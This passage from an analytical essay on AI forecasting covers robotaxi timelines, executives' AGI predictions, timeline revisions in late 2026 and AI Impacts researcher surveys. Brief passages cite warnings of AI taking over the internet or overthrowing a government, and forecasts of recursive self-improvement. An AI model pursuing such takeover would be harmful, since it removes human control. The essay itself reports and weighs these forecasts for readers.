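Tesla's limits are tighter. In October 2026 its taxis operated in parts of six metropolitan areas, mainly on low-speed routes, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*. In the San Francisco Bay Area they still carried safety drivers, as California required. Tesla reported nearly 2 million miles without driver supervision by the end of September. In December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that total included supervised driving. By December its Cybercab, which has no steering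 wheel or pedals, was carrying public passengers in Austin and Dallas. Owners of ordinary Teslas may get unsupervised driving in the second quarter of 2027, but only inside the company's taxi zones.

Driverless cars can still get help from people. When a Waymo car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it can send camera images to a remote worker for advice. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* describes a letter in which Waymo told the US Senate that about 70 of these workers are on duty at any time. Waymo has about 3,000 cars, or about 43 for each worker on duty. Waymo's workers only advise the car, whereas Tesla's remote staff can drive one themselves at up to 10 miles per hour.

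Estimates of how often cars need remote assistance differ greatly. Brooks repeats a common belief that they need it every few miles. Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven companies it asked, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to give a figure. The California data that Hubbard analysed are much better evidence than the common belief. They show 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 per 100 rides and one per 200 miles, though this count may leave out advice given to moving cars.

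### Brooks's predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions, most in the form "no earlier than" a given year, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He expected no driverless taxi service in a major US city before 2021, even one with fixed stops and restricted hours. He predicted services in ten major cities no earlier than 2025, and in fifty of the hundred largest no earlier than 2028. Many readers then thought him very pessimistic. His dates have held so far, unlike the executives'. Waymo would have to more than triple its 15 cities by the start of 2028 to prove the last prediction wrong.

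He was too cautious about taxis that pick people up and drop them off wherever they like. He predicted they would arrive no earlier than 2032, but wrote in January 2025 that Waymo already offered something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco. He did not count this as a missed prediction, because people help the cars remotely and the cars can stop in fewer places than a human driver can. Instead, he created a category called "hemming and hawing" for technology that seems to have arrived but still depends on people behind the scenes. Waymo has also grown faster than he expected in January 2026, when he thought it had a good chance of reaching ten cities by the end of the year.

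A commenter in calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a discussion thread on Hacker News, accused Brooks of "rules lawyering". The commenter cited California figures of about 10,000 miles between disengagements for Waymo in 2024 and argued that a car that needs people so rarely is self-driving. Disengagements are occasions when a person takes over or the automation switches off during testing, so the figures leave out requests for advice. But the complaint is fair about the driving itself, because a Level 4 car has to drive safely even if nobody answers its request, and a Waymo car that loses contact with its advisers is designed to pull over or stop. Brooks has a stronger case about the business, because Waymo can't yet run its service without the advisers.

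The form of his predictions also makes them harder to get wrong. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never, so a forecaster can improve his record by choosing later dates. He gave no probabilities, so his predictions have no Brier score. He now considers one of them, that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027, far too optimistic. He is also the second pessimist on Keenable's list, alongside Hubert Dreyfus, because he predicted that the era of deep learning would end by 2020.

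### Why the dates slipped

Suppose a driverless car completes 99% of its trips without a serious mistake. If a company gives journalists twenty rides, there is an 82% chance that none of them will include a serious mistake (0.99 to the twentieth power). Waymo's California fleet gives about 51,000 rides a day, and at the same success rate about 510 of them would include one. To have only one such ride a day, the fleet would need a success rate of 99.998%.

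The standard is about as high if "serious mistake" means a crash that injures somebody. Human drivers have 3.77 such crashes per million miles in the areas where Waymo operates, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The average passenger ride in California is 4.25 miles, so that rate gives 16 injury crashes per million rides (3.77 × 4.25), or one in about 62,000. A car that failed on 1% of rides would be more than 600 times as dangerous. If its engineers halved the failure rate every year, they would need over nine years to match human drivers, so an executive who rode in it and thought it nearly finished could easily be wrong by a decade.

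A demonstration drive is too short to show whether a car is as safe as a human driver. Musk's coast-to-coast drive would have covered about 2,800 miles, and a car with ten times the human rate of injury crashes would complete that distance without one about nine times in ten. To be 95% confident that a car had no more injury crashes per mile than human drivers, a company would need about 187,000 consecutive rides of average length without an injury crash. Waymo has now driven far more than that. Over 271 million miles to June 2026, it recorded 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human figure. Waymo compiled the comparison itself, but the difference is large.

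Much of the remaining difficulty comes from individually rare situations. Brooks describes a delivery truck parked on his steep street in San Francisco with a nine-foot load sticking out beyond its side. An empty Waymo car tried three times to squeeze past, and he stood in its way each time. He thinks any human driver would have understood and turned around, and he suspects a remote worker eventually told the car to do so. Engineers can fix that case, but new ones arise in a city every day, and nobody can list them in advance.

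Rare situations can also affect the whole fleet at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a request for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked intersections until Waymo suspended the service. A system that needs help on 4 rides in 100 works well when the requests are spread over the day, but much less well when they all come in one evening.

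Supervised driving can hide these problems because the person at the wheel handles the rare cases before anyone learns what the car would have done alone. Waymo calls the attempt to turn driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit", according to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*. Waymo competes with Tesla, so it has an interest in criticizing this approach. Tesla did move from supervised to unsupervised taxis, but six years after Musk's deadline and only in limited areas.

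### How far the case applies to software agents

Software agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, often make mistakes that are less harmful and easier to fix than those of driverless cars. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that a car has no "refresh" button. A payroll agent that misreads a timesheet can redo the calculation before anybody gets paid, and its developers can test it on last year's timesheets thousands of times without hurting anyone. Agents are also easier to copy. Every additional taxi needs a vehicle, sensors and a place to charge, and many new areas require a permit, but an agent that works in one bakery could be working in thousands of others the next day.

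Small error rates still add up over long jobs, however. If a job has 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes 37% of jobs without an error. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, that rises to about 90%. Recovering from errors therefore matters as much as skill at each step, and a short demonstration tests it poorly. Some software mistakes are also hard to reverse, such as a payment to a stranger's account. Copies of an agent also share its faults, so thousands of bakeries could underpay their staff at the same time.

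The record of driverless cars is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will soon work unsupervised where mistakes are serious and hard to undo. It is weaker evidence against forecasts that the automated coder will arrive soon, because programmers can test much of its code before anyone relies on it.

### Who stayed in control

People have kept control of driverless cars so far, partly because the cars are easy to see, count and stop. Companies need permission to carry passengers in California, where the regulator approved Waymo's expansion into Sacramento and San Diego only in August 2026. Texas and Florida, where most of Tesla's taxis are, impose fewer restrictions. Authorities can also withdraw permission. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reports that they ordered robotaxis off San Francisco's streets in 2023 after the cars had blocked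 traffic, obstructed emergency crews and injured bystanders. General Motors suspended its Cruise taxi service in late 2023 and closed it in December 2024.

This control depended on information that companies did not always provide. Brooks writes that Cruise was not entirely open about its safety problems, including an accident in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance.

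Remote staff can also cause mistakes. Every company assured Markey's office that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information.

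## Recent predictions by company leaders and prominent researchers

Many of the people who give the most widely quoted dates for human-level AI are forecasting their own products, as were the executives who promised driverless cars. They see new systems months before the public does, but they also need investors to believe in their future products. Their predictions since 2016 concern programming, research and office work, and some of the deadlines have passed.

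### Four deadlines that have passed

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists all four predictions in this table as missed. The project is anonymous and uses AI models to check its verdicts. Its "missed" label covers four quite different results.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | What there is to measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will "do better than radiologists", so people should stop training them | 2021 | 30,723 American radiologists in 2014 and 36,024 in 2023 | Failed for jobs; depends on the reading for image analysis |
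| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | No agreed test | Failed |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | AI assisted with about 5.7% of work tasks | Depends on the reading |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve | September 2025 and March 2026 | Shares that Google and Anthropic report for themselves | Late |

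Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would overtake radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The Ledger tested this by counting radiologists, whose number rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, and there was still a shortage. But Hinton's prediction was about skill, and a headcount can't show whether software reads scans better than doctors do. He told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even if he meant only image analysis, his advice was bad, because radiologists also carry out procedures and advise other doctors, so hospitals might still need just as many of them if a program read scans better.

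Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, never said how to tell whether an AI was smarter than every human. If it has to beat the best person in every field, he was clearly wrong, because in November 2026 even the forecasters with the shortest timelines still expected such an AI to come later. In January 2026 he moved his predicted date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest.

Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hedged his prediction with the word "may". Agents did go on sale in 2025, and many programmers used them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the 5.7% figure in the table, which was higher than most forecasters had expected. But that figure counts tasks in which AI helped a person, which is far less than an agent holding a job, and Todd found no large effect on employment or GDP by October 2026.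 Altman's prediction was therefore right only if joining the workforce means that some companies used agents, not that agents changed what companies in general produced.

The Ledger credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with its only hit, a prediction that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, as a Google DeepMind system did. But Yudkowsky had given it at least a 16% chance, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who bet against him, had given it 8%, so neither expected it to happen. On those figures, Yudkowsky's Brier score is about 0.71 and Christiano's about 0.85 (lower is better). Both would have scored better by saying 50%.

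### How much code AI writes

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, did not say whose code he meant. Nobody measures AI's share of all the world's code, but two companies have published figures for their own. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, put AI's share of the company's new code at more than a quarter in October 2024, about half in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, states that its AI model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

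Google was therefore not much more than halfway to 90% when Amodei's six months ended. Amodei said in October 2025 that his prediction had already come true inside Anthropic. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of "over 80%" published in May 2026, unless he was counting something different. Still, hardly anyone outside the industry expected the share to rise so fast. Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders said six months, they should have said six to eighteen. It fits this case well, since May 2026 was fourteen months after the prediction.

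A high share of AI-written code is also weaker evidence of automation than it seems. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines a day by hand and an AI system then adds 9,000 more. AI now writes 90% of the team's code, though the programmers write as much as before. Suppose AI instead replaces 90% of the coding work of a programmer who spent 30% of her week writing code. She saves 27% of her week but still has to decide what to build and check the result. Google counts code that its engineers have approved, so its figure shows a high level of deployment but is weak evidence of autonomy.

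### The open forecasts

| Who and when | Forecast | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | AI that outperforms leading experts in most fields could arrive "as early as 2026" | 2026 or later |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | About 2030 to 2035 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A true automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its own successor with no human involvement | 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
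| Demis Hassabis, 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| Hinton, 2023 | AI surpasses human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence" | 2028 to 2043 |
| Yann LeCun, 2024 | Human-level AI is about a decade away | About 2034 |
| Andrej Karpathy, 2025 | AGI is about a decade away | About 2035 |
| Gary Marcus | No date; AI will not be able to do eight out of ten listed hard tasks by the end of 2027 | After 2027 |

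Amodei reached his date by extrapolating from AI models' progress on many tests, where they had gone from roughly school level to doctoral level within a few years. By September 2026 he had a further reason, *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. He published an essay that month asking for slower development. According to Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, he warned in the essay that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, also argues from recursive self-improvement. His forecast is one of the few in the table that can be scored properly, because he gave percentages, which The Decoder reported in May 2026.

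Altman bases his confidence on the fact that deep learning has kept improving as companies gave it more computing power and data. His statements about AGI are less precise than his date for superintelligence. Lockwood, who collects such statements, records that Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term" in 2025. Altman has also told a reporter that OpenAI was "not quite yet" at AGI, but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of that year. Only OpenAI could check that forecast, because nobody else can use the system and only Altman can apply his definition of AGI.

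In October 2025 Altman announced two internal goals for OpenAI, an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028, and added that the company might fail completely. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had reached the first goal on 6 September. It defines the intern as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI chose both this definition and the measurements. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. An automated researcher would have to manage without that help and choose what to work on, so the second goal requires a different kind of ability as well as the ability to complete longer tasks.

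Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gives later dates than Amodei because he thinks today's systems still lack abilities such as consistent reasoning and long-term planning. He thinks researchers may need one or two more breakthroughs to supply them. Hinton used to think human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away. He shortened that estimate in 2023, partly because identical copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it almost instantly, which people cannot do.

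LeCun, for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the industry is improving the wrong kind of system. Large language models (LLMs) learn mainly from text, and in his view they'll never understand the physical world well enough to plan in it. Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He wants to build "world models" instead, which learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings.

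Karpathy helped found OpenAI and later led the development of Tesla's self-driving software. Drawing on that experience, he thinks that going from 90% reliability to 99%, and then from 99% to 99.9%, each takes about as much work as reaching 90% did. He expects agents to need the same long series of improvements, and he thinks they also need to learn on the job, as a new employee does.

These dates are closer together than the tone of the debate suggests. A decade from LeCun's statement is 2034, which falls within both Hassabis's and Altman's ranges. LeCun and Altman disagree mainly about whether present methods will produce the predicted AI. Its arrival in 2034 would settle that dispute only if people could also agree on which methods had produced it.

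Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that LLMs are unreliable because they have no explicit model of the world. He has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI will not be able to do eight out of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, and a panel of judges will decide the outcome. His annual predictions are less precise. He predicted in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* that AI would become an issue in the American midterm elections, and opposition to data centres did become one. He also wrote that people would remember 2025 as the year of the peak bubble. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. This doesn't refute Marcus, because he had allowed that valuations might rise before they fell, but his prediction means little until they do fall.

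Marcus was less accurate about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would make rapid progress on unsolved problems, and Marcus called this "pure fantasy". OpenAI has since claimed to have solved hundreds of such problems, including one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. That proof still lacked formal validation in October 2026.

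### Who changed position in autumn 2026

On 19 November, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for Defense One, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Several people with a public record on the question had revised their dates in the previous two weeks:

- Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had expected a superhuman AI researcher in about 2030. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had given a date of about 2030 when the group moved its forecasts later at the end of December 2025, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported.
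- Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away.
- Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if development continues unslowed, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

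Lifland and his colleagues said their biggest single reason was a report that METR published on 5 November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Patel also cites the report, though he had started to change his mind earlier. He had watched AI improve quickly in mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer, and he thinks much of AI research can be checked in a similar way.

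The many revisions in these two weeks are far from independent, which makes them weaker evidence than their number suggests. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and has given a similar warning. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on parts of his essay. Several of the forecasts also depend on METR's estimate and will be wrong if it is wrong.

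Others changed their predictions less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already expected fast progress, and he thinks some of those who changed their minds are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI more competent than any human expert will emerge from an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. If this has not happened by then, Erdil's Brier score on the question (lower is better) will be 0.04 and Kokotajlo's will be above 0.25; if it has, Erdil's will be 0.64 and Kokotajlo's below 0.25.

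### "AGI 2027"

One of the hardest forecasts to score is in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) and reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It comes without a definition of AGI, a probability or a named judge. The rules of the State of AI Report (2026) require every prediction to have a named event, a threshold and a deadline, but this one has only the deadline. More than a fifth of the researchers polled in October 2026 said that AGI already existed, so a grader with a loose definition could mark the prediction correct before 2027 begins, while one who used the Forecasting Research Institute's stricter definition could have to wait decades.

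A similar prediction on the same list is much easier to test. The prediction is that an autonomous team of AI systems, setting its own agenda, will beat human-led research on AI models when given equal time and computing power. The graders would still have to choose which human team to compare it with, but they would know what to look for.

The authors grade their own predictions, and they scored their 2025 list as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Counting a partial hit as half, that is 45%, the second-lowest score in eight years. Some of the partial hits were generous. They had predicted that a cyberattack would cause an emergency debate at NATO or the United Nations, and they gave themselves half credit because the Security Council had discussed AI risks without any such attack. They also took half credit for predicting a Supreme Court ruling that never came, because the executive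 order they expected the Court to strike down did exist. If both count as misses, the score falls to 35%.

They publish the reason for every grade, which lets readers find such cases and is more than most forecasters do. Their publisher, Air Street Capital, is a venture capital firm, so it has a financial interest in the subject even though no AI company sponsors the report. By contrast, *hurtling through 2026* (2026) picks an easier and a harder task in each of five categories and gives each easier task an 80% chance and each harder one a 20% chance. If those odds are right, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be achieved by the end of the year.

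### Private knowledge and salesmanship

Company leaders know things that outsiders don't. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the recent acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. In September, Anthropic had estimated that AI was speeding up its progress by at least 1.5 times. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent outside researcher, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR then estimated about 2 times, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic seems to have been closer this time, although Greenblatt's upper figure is at the bottom of METR's range.

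However, an unreleased model is only months ahead of the public ones. Access to it helps a chief executive predict next spring's products, but helps much less with predictions about 2030. A leader with real private knowledge should therefore be much more accurate than outsiders on short forecasts and lose most of that advantage on long ones. A leader who is merely promoting the company should be too optimistic on both. Amodei's prediction about code was too early by months rather than decades, which fits private knowledge mixed with some optimism.

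Company leaders have a financial interest in high expectations, which help them raise money and hire staff. Sceptics have interests too. LeCun left Meta and founded a company to build the world models that he says should replace LLMs, so his fundraising also depends on a forecast. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting LLMs, and would lose some of that reputation if LLMs led to AGI. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. These interests are a reason to prefer claims that other people can check, though they don't show that anyone is wrong.

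Company leaders' statements about what their AI does today deserve more trust than their forecasts, because in the United States a company that misleads investors about the present risks a lawsuit, while the law largely protects forecasts that come with a suitable warning. The personal blog post *2027*, by therandomarchivist, reports that Pichai told investors in October 2026 that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster, and that he expected more of this over the next twelve months.

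Giving something up also helps to show that somebody is sincere. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. He was not trying to raise the company's share price. But his resignation isn't evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, because a sincere person can still be wrong about dates.

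Better evidence would come from data that outsiders can examine. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it depends on their permission for access. One of the report's authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. OpenAI then published richer data about itself. Mother Jones reports that on a similar measure, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress. The companies may really differ, or the two measures may not be comparable, and nobody can tell which while Anthropic's evidence is secret.

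Records of ordinary work would be even more informative. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares test results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that the systems handle much shorter tasks in real work than the tests imply. The length of task that AI could handle with 80% success inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular forecasts had projected. A reader who uses AI every day likewise complained to Patel that he saw nothing like the claimed progress at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel largely accepts this for ordinary jobs, because the models still learn poorly from experience. His forecast depends on AI research being easier to automate than most office work.

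Companies could settle part of the argument without revealing trade secrets. Before each release, they could give an outside auditor a sealed forecast of how the new model will do on a fixed set of real tasks, which the auditor could open a year later. OpenAI could also publish, every few months, the share of the same kinds of task on which people have to step in to help its research agents. If that share falls from over half to almost nothing well before March 2028, outsiders will have good reason to believe the target is realistic before OpenAI says it has met it.

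## Surveys of AI researchers on timing

Unlike public predictions, surveys also include the views of researchers who would never have announced a date. In an early survey, published in 1973 by the British AI researcher Donald Michie, 42% of computer scientists expected human-level intelligence to take more than fifty years.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a lower standard than HLMI. But about two-thirds of the replies came from attendees of two conferences, one on AGI and one on the philosophy and theory of AI. People who attend AGI conferences probably expect AGI sooner than most AI researchers do.

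### From one researcher's answers to a group forecast

AI Impacts avoids this problem by writing to every researcher it can reach who published at certain leading venues in the previous year, rather than choosing the experts itself. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and from 2023 there were six. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their method that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that respondents received about $50 each.

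The 2023 survey gave each respondent a random subset of its questions. 1,714 people estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, and 774 estimated when full automation of labor (FAOL) would. Each respondent also estimated when AI would be able to do four of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. Because the assignment was random, each smaller group should resemble the respondents as a whole.

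Suppose one researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 70. The analysts then look for the gamma curve that comes closest to these three points. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale, so it usually can't pass through all three exactly. For this researcher, a shape of 2 and a scale of 18 years work well, and the formula is fairly simple:

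F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/18) × e^(−t/18)

| Years after the survey | Her answer | The curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10.7% |
| 20 | Not asked | 30.5% |
| 30 | 50% | 49.6% |
| 70 | 90% | 90.0% |
| 100 | Not asked | 97.5% |

The probabilities for 20 and 100 years depend partly on the analysts' choice of curve. A respondent might think that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will either arrive within 15 years or take a century, but a gamma curve fits that view poorly because its yearly probabilities have only one peak.

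Suppose a colleague answers 2, 7 and 15 years. A gamma curve with a shape of 2 and a scale of 4 years fits his answers well. To combine the two forecasts, the analysts average the curves year by year. At 13 years, his curve has reached 84% and hers 16%, so the average is 50% and the group's forecast is 13 years, whereas the midpoint between their own 50% dates is 18.5 years. The published "50% year" therefore comes from the averaged curve and can differ by years from the date a typical respondent would give.

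Grace and colleagues publish a confidence interval around the average curve. The interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people replied, which made the average more precise. The researchers surveyed still disagreed widely.

### The dates in four rounds

| Fielded | Respondents analysed | Response rate | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
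| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The researchers had answered 21 months earlier, so the 2042 date reflects their views before the coding agents of 2025 and 2026 went on sale. Portfolio, reporting on the same round, gives the HLMI date from 2022 as 2059 instead of 2060.

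Over eight years, the wait AI researchers predicted for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that drop were time passing, and the rest came from researchers moving their predicted date 19 years earlier. They made nearly all of that revision after summer 2022. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT, the predicted date moved 13 years earlier.

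Forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, 21 had earlier forecast dates and 11 had later ones, and the average date came forward by only one year. Grace and colleagues also compared 18 tasks with the 2016 round and found that 15 of them had later dates, even though HLMI had an earlier one. A researcher who expects HLMI sooner should usually expect the steps toward it sooner too, so the inconsistency suggests that answers about HLMI partly reflect a general impression of AI progress.

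The median respondent in 2023 gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. That is much slower progress after HLMI than the recursive self-improvement that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark describe.

### Years or probabilities

Researchers' forecasts differed greatly depending on whether they were asked to name a year for a given probability or a probability for a given year, although people with a settled view should give matching answers to both. In 2023, the answers of those who named years put a 50% chance at 2040, 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities implied 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

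The effect also appeared in 2016, when the median respondent asked to name the year with a 50% chance chose one 40 years ahead, but the median respondent asked for the probability in 40 years gave only 30%. It is weaker for some narrower tasks. Levermore (2023), writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked ten and found that asking for probabilities gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two.

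The 17-year difference between the two wordings is larger than the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. The wording difference does not explain the shift, because both rounds mixed the wordings in the same way. Even the longer 2023 figure, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. The surveys are therefore better evidence of a shift in researchers' expectations toward earlier dates than of the decade in which HLMI will arrive.

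### The 56-year gap

The forecasts for HLMI, which covers every task, and FAOL, which covers every occupation, are even further apart. The gap narrowed from 104 years in 2022 to 56 in 2024, but the predicted wait for HLMI has shrunk proportionally more than the wait for FAOL. The wait for FAOL was 2.7 times as long as the wait for HLMI in 2016 and 4.1 times as long in 2024.

The HLMI question's extra assumption, that science continues without major disruption, can account for some of the gap. If the researcher whose 50% date was 30 years away also thinks there is a 20% chance that a disruption stops HLMI from ever arriving, her overall chance of HLMI reaches 50% only when her original curve reaches 62.5% (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5), which takes 38 years. Those eight extra years are a small part of a gap of 56 years or more. The assumption would explain most of the gap only if researchers thought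 a lasting disruption was almost as likely as not.

The order of the questions may matter more. The occupation questions that come before FAOL remind people of jobs that are hard to automate, whereas the HLMI question lets them think about AI in general. Alternatively, most respondents may have had no settled view. Only 7.6% in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. The blogger Scott Alexander argues for this explanation in *Through a Glass Darkly*, comparing the gap with a 2010 poll in which more people supported military service by "gays" than by "homosexuals".

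The 2016 answers look like rough impressions too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports median waits of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation of labor. With medians this round, respondents probably meant little more than "a very long time".

Answers to a different question give some support to the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. If each field kept its past pace, the median field would get there in 19 years. This is close to the 24-year forecast for HLMI in the same round and far from the 93-year forecast for FAOL. But some fields would take much longer than the median, and FAOL can't happen until the slowest field gets there.

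AI Impacts could learn more by asking the same people both questions, in random order and with the same instruction about disruption. If the gap between the answers persisted, it could ask them which occupation they thought would remain once machines could do every task. Until somebody does this, quoting 2042 without 2098 makes researchers look more certain than they are.

Adamczewski pointed out that the choice of statistics also matters. In December 2024, AI Impacts posted Ben Weinstein-Raun's reanalysis of the 2023 data, with new charts and open-source code. Anyone can now rerun the analysis with a different family of curves or a different way of averaging. The journal version of Grace and colleagues' paper, published ten months later, still gives 2047 and 2116, so the reanalysis did not change the main dates.

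### Who did not answer

The response rate has fallen in every round. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It then removed the 23% of replies that came from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. In its defence of the 2023 survey, AI Impacts had criticised a rival survey for apparently excluding 20% of completed responses. Removing people invited by mistake is reasonable, but it shows how hard it is to compile an accurate list of AI researchers.

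Grace and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that a response rate of about 10% is normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A low rate biases the results only if the people who reply have different opinions from those who don't. Researchers worried about AI might be keener to take part, for instance, and the survey includes questions about extinction. But the invitation did not mention risk, 95% of those who started in 2023 finished, and only about a tenth reported a strong prior interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human AI.

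AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average, and those who did respond expected HLMI sooner. Correcting for this would make the group's predicted date earlier. These checks are better than those in most surveys of AI researchers, but comparing backgrounds cannot show what the 85 or 90% who did not respond think about timing.

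A more serious problem is that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks this is because these companies publish less and less at the venues where it finds researchers to invite. Researchers at these companies see unreleased models. Including more of them would probably make the predicted date earlier, judging by the Anthropic employees who were much more confident than other American workers that AI would soon do most of their job. It is harder to say whether the date would also be more accurate, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a company trying to build it.

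### Scoring the 2016 milestones

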